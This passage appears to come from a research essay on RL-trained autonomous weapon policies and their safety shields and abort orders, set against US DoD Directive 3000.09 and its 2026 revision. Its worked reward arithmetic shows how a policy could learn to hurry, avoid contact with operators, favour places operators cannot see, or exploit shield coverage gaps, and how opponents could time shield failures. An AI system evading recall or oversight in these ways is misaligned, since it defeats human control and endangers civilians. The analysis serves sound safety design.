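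The directive also calls for verification and realistic testing, including against adaptive opponents. If a system changes after testing, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) likewise reports that weapon systems need extensive testing, reviews and management oversight before approval. These provisions concern the finished weapon. They don't specify whether a policy should train behind its shield, and they don't require a separate test with the shield off.

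The directive is under revision. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered an update to account for AI's rapidly changing capabilities. His memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a 90-day deadline. A limited search found no published replacement for the 2023 text.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision. Gallego (2026) says the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow for termination and resist manipulation by adversaries. He asked how the new version would preserve protections against friendly fire and civilian harm.

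Testing before deployment may also miss problems that appear later. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small and includes non-weapon tools and early-stage projects. Still, without monitoring, nobody could tell whether a policy was triggering its shield more often in use than in testing.

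Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. Aborts would matter more in such systems, because calling off an action would be one of the main controls left to the person monitoring it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that current AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

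### How a weapon's abort changes the three questions

The shields tested so far mostly enforce physical limits, act on board within one time step, and return control once the danger has passed. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish such shields from *latched* ones, which keep control until specified conditions are met. An abort that ends a mission is a latched shield that never returns control.

No experiment has measured how these differences affect a weapon policy. The directions in the table are inferred from the theory and from experiments on other systems.

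| Feature of a weapon's abort | Avoidance | Use of coverage gaps | Behaviour if the abort fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| It costs the mission | Stronger | More tempting where the policy can recognise the gap | Fewer forbidden proposals if training penalises them, but an unstopped mission looks like success |
| It depends on human or legal judgement | Weaker or aimed at the wrong cues | More gaps, and harder to count | Worse, because the policy cannot supply the missing judgement |
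| The order can arrive late or not at all | May become avoidance of contact | Adds a gap near the end of the mission | Failures become more common |
| An opponent can provoke it | Less closely tied to real danger | More use, because the opponent can search for gaps | Failures can coincide with the worst moments |

### The cost of an aborted mission

A small correction usually delays a reward, while an abort removes it. Suppose a policy is rewarded only for completing a mission and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A correction that delays completion by two steps reduces the discounted reward by about 2 percent, so the loss from an abort is about 50 times as large. A policy that responds to overrides therefore has a much stronger incentive to avoid aborts than to avoid small corrections.

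The same incentive applies to gaps in the shield's coverage. If the shield fails at random, a large loss still discourages forbidden proposals, as in the speed-cap example. But if it fails in a recognisable place or situation, the policy can save the whole mission by seeking that out. A larger loss from an abort should therefore reduce careless violations but increase the reward for finding a reliable way around the shield.

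Designers can change this incentive by choosing the reward for an aborted mission in training. If the reward equals what the policy would have received by continuing, the policy has no incentive to avoid the abort. A lower reward encourages the policy to avoid aborts, and a higher one encourages it to provoke them. The constant reward in the pendulum task guarded against the last problem.

A single penalty for every abort would not suit designers who want a policy to avoid no-strike areas but not recall orders.

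Mission-ending aborts also make shield dependence harder to detect from a drop in return and success. If a recall order fails to stop a weapon, the policy may finish its mission and receive more reward than if the recall had worked. The failed recall would look like an improvement in a test based on mission success, so the test needs a separate record of missions that should have stopped.

Training that ends at the abort also gives the policy no experience of what follows an abort order that fails to take effect. Unless the policy's observations include the order and it has been trained to respond to it, it will probably continue the task, because training rewarded continuing in every similar situation.

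### Judgements that the policy cannot observe

Auto GCAS can compare an aircraft's path with the terrain, but a person may call off an attack because of new intelligence, a change in orders or a legal judgement about expected civilian harm. Two situations can therefore give the weapon the same sensor readings and still require different decisions.

If nothing in the policy's observations predicts these orders, the policy cannot learn which situations to avoid. It can still learn to finish sooner. Suppose that at each step an abort arrives with probability q and ends the mission with no reward. The value of a reward n steps away is then

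(γ(1 − q))ⁿ × reward

In the earlier example, with γ at 0.99 and no aborts, a detour from 15 steps to 17 reduced the discounted reward by about 0.017. If aborts arrive on 1 percent of steps, the expected discounted reward is 0.74 at 15 steps and 0.71 at 17. The same detour then reduces it by about 0.029, roughly 70 percent more, even if the detour is the safer route. A reward-maximising learner would hurry, which also gives the operator less time to intervene. Q-learning that stores executed actions would not respond this way.

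If the policy can observe something that tends to accompany recall orders, it may learn to avoid that instead. For example, if operators order more recalls near buildings, the policy may learn to keep away from buildings, which might avoid a real risk to civilians. But if operators order more recalls where they can see events clearly, the policy could learn to prefer places they cannot see well.

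The missing information also makes coverage gaps harder to measure. An experimenter can count the collisions a flight-safety shield missed, because the simulator records every collision. To count missed aborts, the experimenter needs an independent judgement of which missions should have stopped, and qualified people may disagree. In the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a network could imitate a person's decisions well when the forbidden events were easy to recognise on the screen. That result is little evidence that a network could imitate judgements based on information missing from its input.

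In these cases, the policy has to depend on the operator. An override penalty can teach it to propose a lower speed, but cannot teach it about intelligence that reaches only the operator. If the operator's order fails, even a well-trained policy may continue the attack. At best, training can teach it to stop or ask for instructions when it recognises that it has lost contact.

### Late and missing orders

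A flight-safety shield usually runs aboard the vehicle and checks every action. A recall order takes effect only after a person has noticed a problem and decided to act, and the message has arrived. Hobbs and colleagues list lost communications among the common causes of hazards in their flight test, even though they assume no opponent interferes. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, named degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks as possible causes of weapon failures.

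Because stopping a weapon takes time, a person cannot correct problems that appear just before the last moment an abort can work. Suppose a recall is possible for 60 seconds, and the person and the radio link together need 12 seconds to stop the weapon. Problems that first appear in the last 12 seconds, a fifth of the period, come too late. If the policy learns to hurry and shortens the period to 30 seconds, that share rises to 40 percent.

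If engineers expect delays and lost messages in use, they need to include them in training and testing. This can help the algorithm learn what happens when an order fails. It also meets one assumption behind the proofs of safe interruptibility, that interruptions sometimes fail during learning.

But if the link sometimes fails, training a policy to maximise reward can teach it to avoid contact. Suppose a completed mission is worth 10 and an aborted one nothing. If orders stop 20 percent of missions where the link works and 2 percent where it does not, the expected rewards are 8 and 9.8. Staying out of contact raises the expected reward by 1.8, so a reward-maximising policy would take a detour to avoid contact if the detour reduced the reward by less than that.

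Storing the executed action after a recall can remove this incentive in the algorithms for which Langlois and Everitt proved the result. Designers could also make a lost link trigger an automatic abort. The policy would then fail the mission if it lost contact, which would create an incentive to preserve the link, but an opponent could stop the mission by jamming the signal.

### Opponents who provoke aborts

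Unlike the terrain that triggers a collision avoidance system, an opponent who understands a weapon's abort rules might trigger an abort on purpose. The opponent could jam a link that the weapon needs or fake a situation in which attacks are forbidden. Have Leash offers no evidence on this because Hobbs and colleagues assumed an uncontested environment.

If simulated opponents provoke aborts during training, the policy loses the same reward whether or not the abort was justified. It may learn to avoid the opponents' tricks, but it may also learn to avoid harmless situations that resemble them. Designers could reduce the penalty for provoked aborts, but they would have to distinguish these from genuine ones. Mistaking a genuine abort for a provoked one would weaken the policy's incentive to avoid real dangers.

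An opponent may also be able to lead a policy often into gaps in the shield's coverage that the policy would rarely encounter by chance. Some opponents may want to cause harm rather than prevent an attack. Gallego warns that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into incidents that damage US access to bases in allied countries. A shield could stop such an incident only if its rules covered the situation the adversary created.

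The touchdown game provides only limited evidence about opponents, because the researchers did not train new players to beat the finished policies. A weapon's opponent would have reason to search for behaviour that makes the weapon abort or fail to abort.

An opponent can also affect when a shield fails. Suppose the shield is unavailable on 1 percent of steps and the policy proposes a dangerous action on 1 percent of steps. If the two events are independent, they coincide on 0.01 percent of steps. If an opponent can disable the shield whenever the policy is about to propose a dangerous action, the two can coincide on as many as 1 percent of steps. The shield's average failure rate is the same in both cases, but the number of dangerous actions that get through can be 100 times higher in the second.
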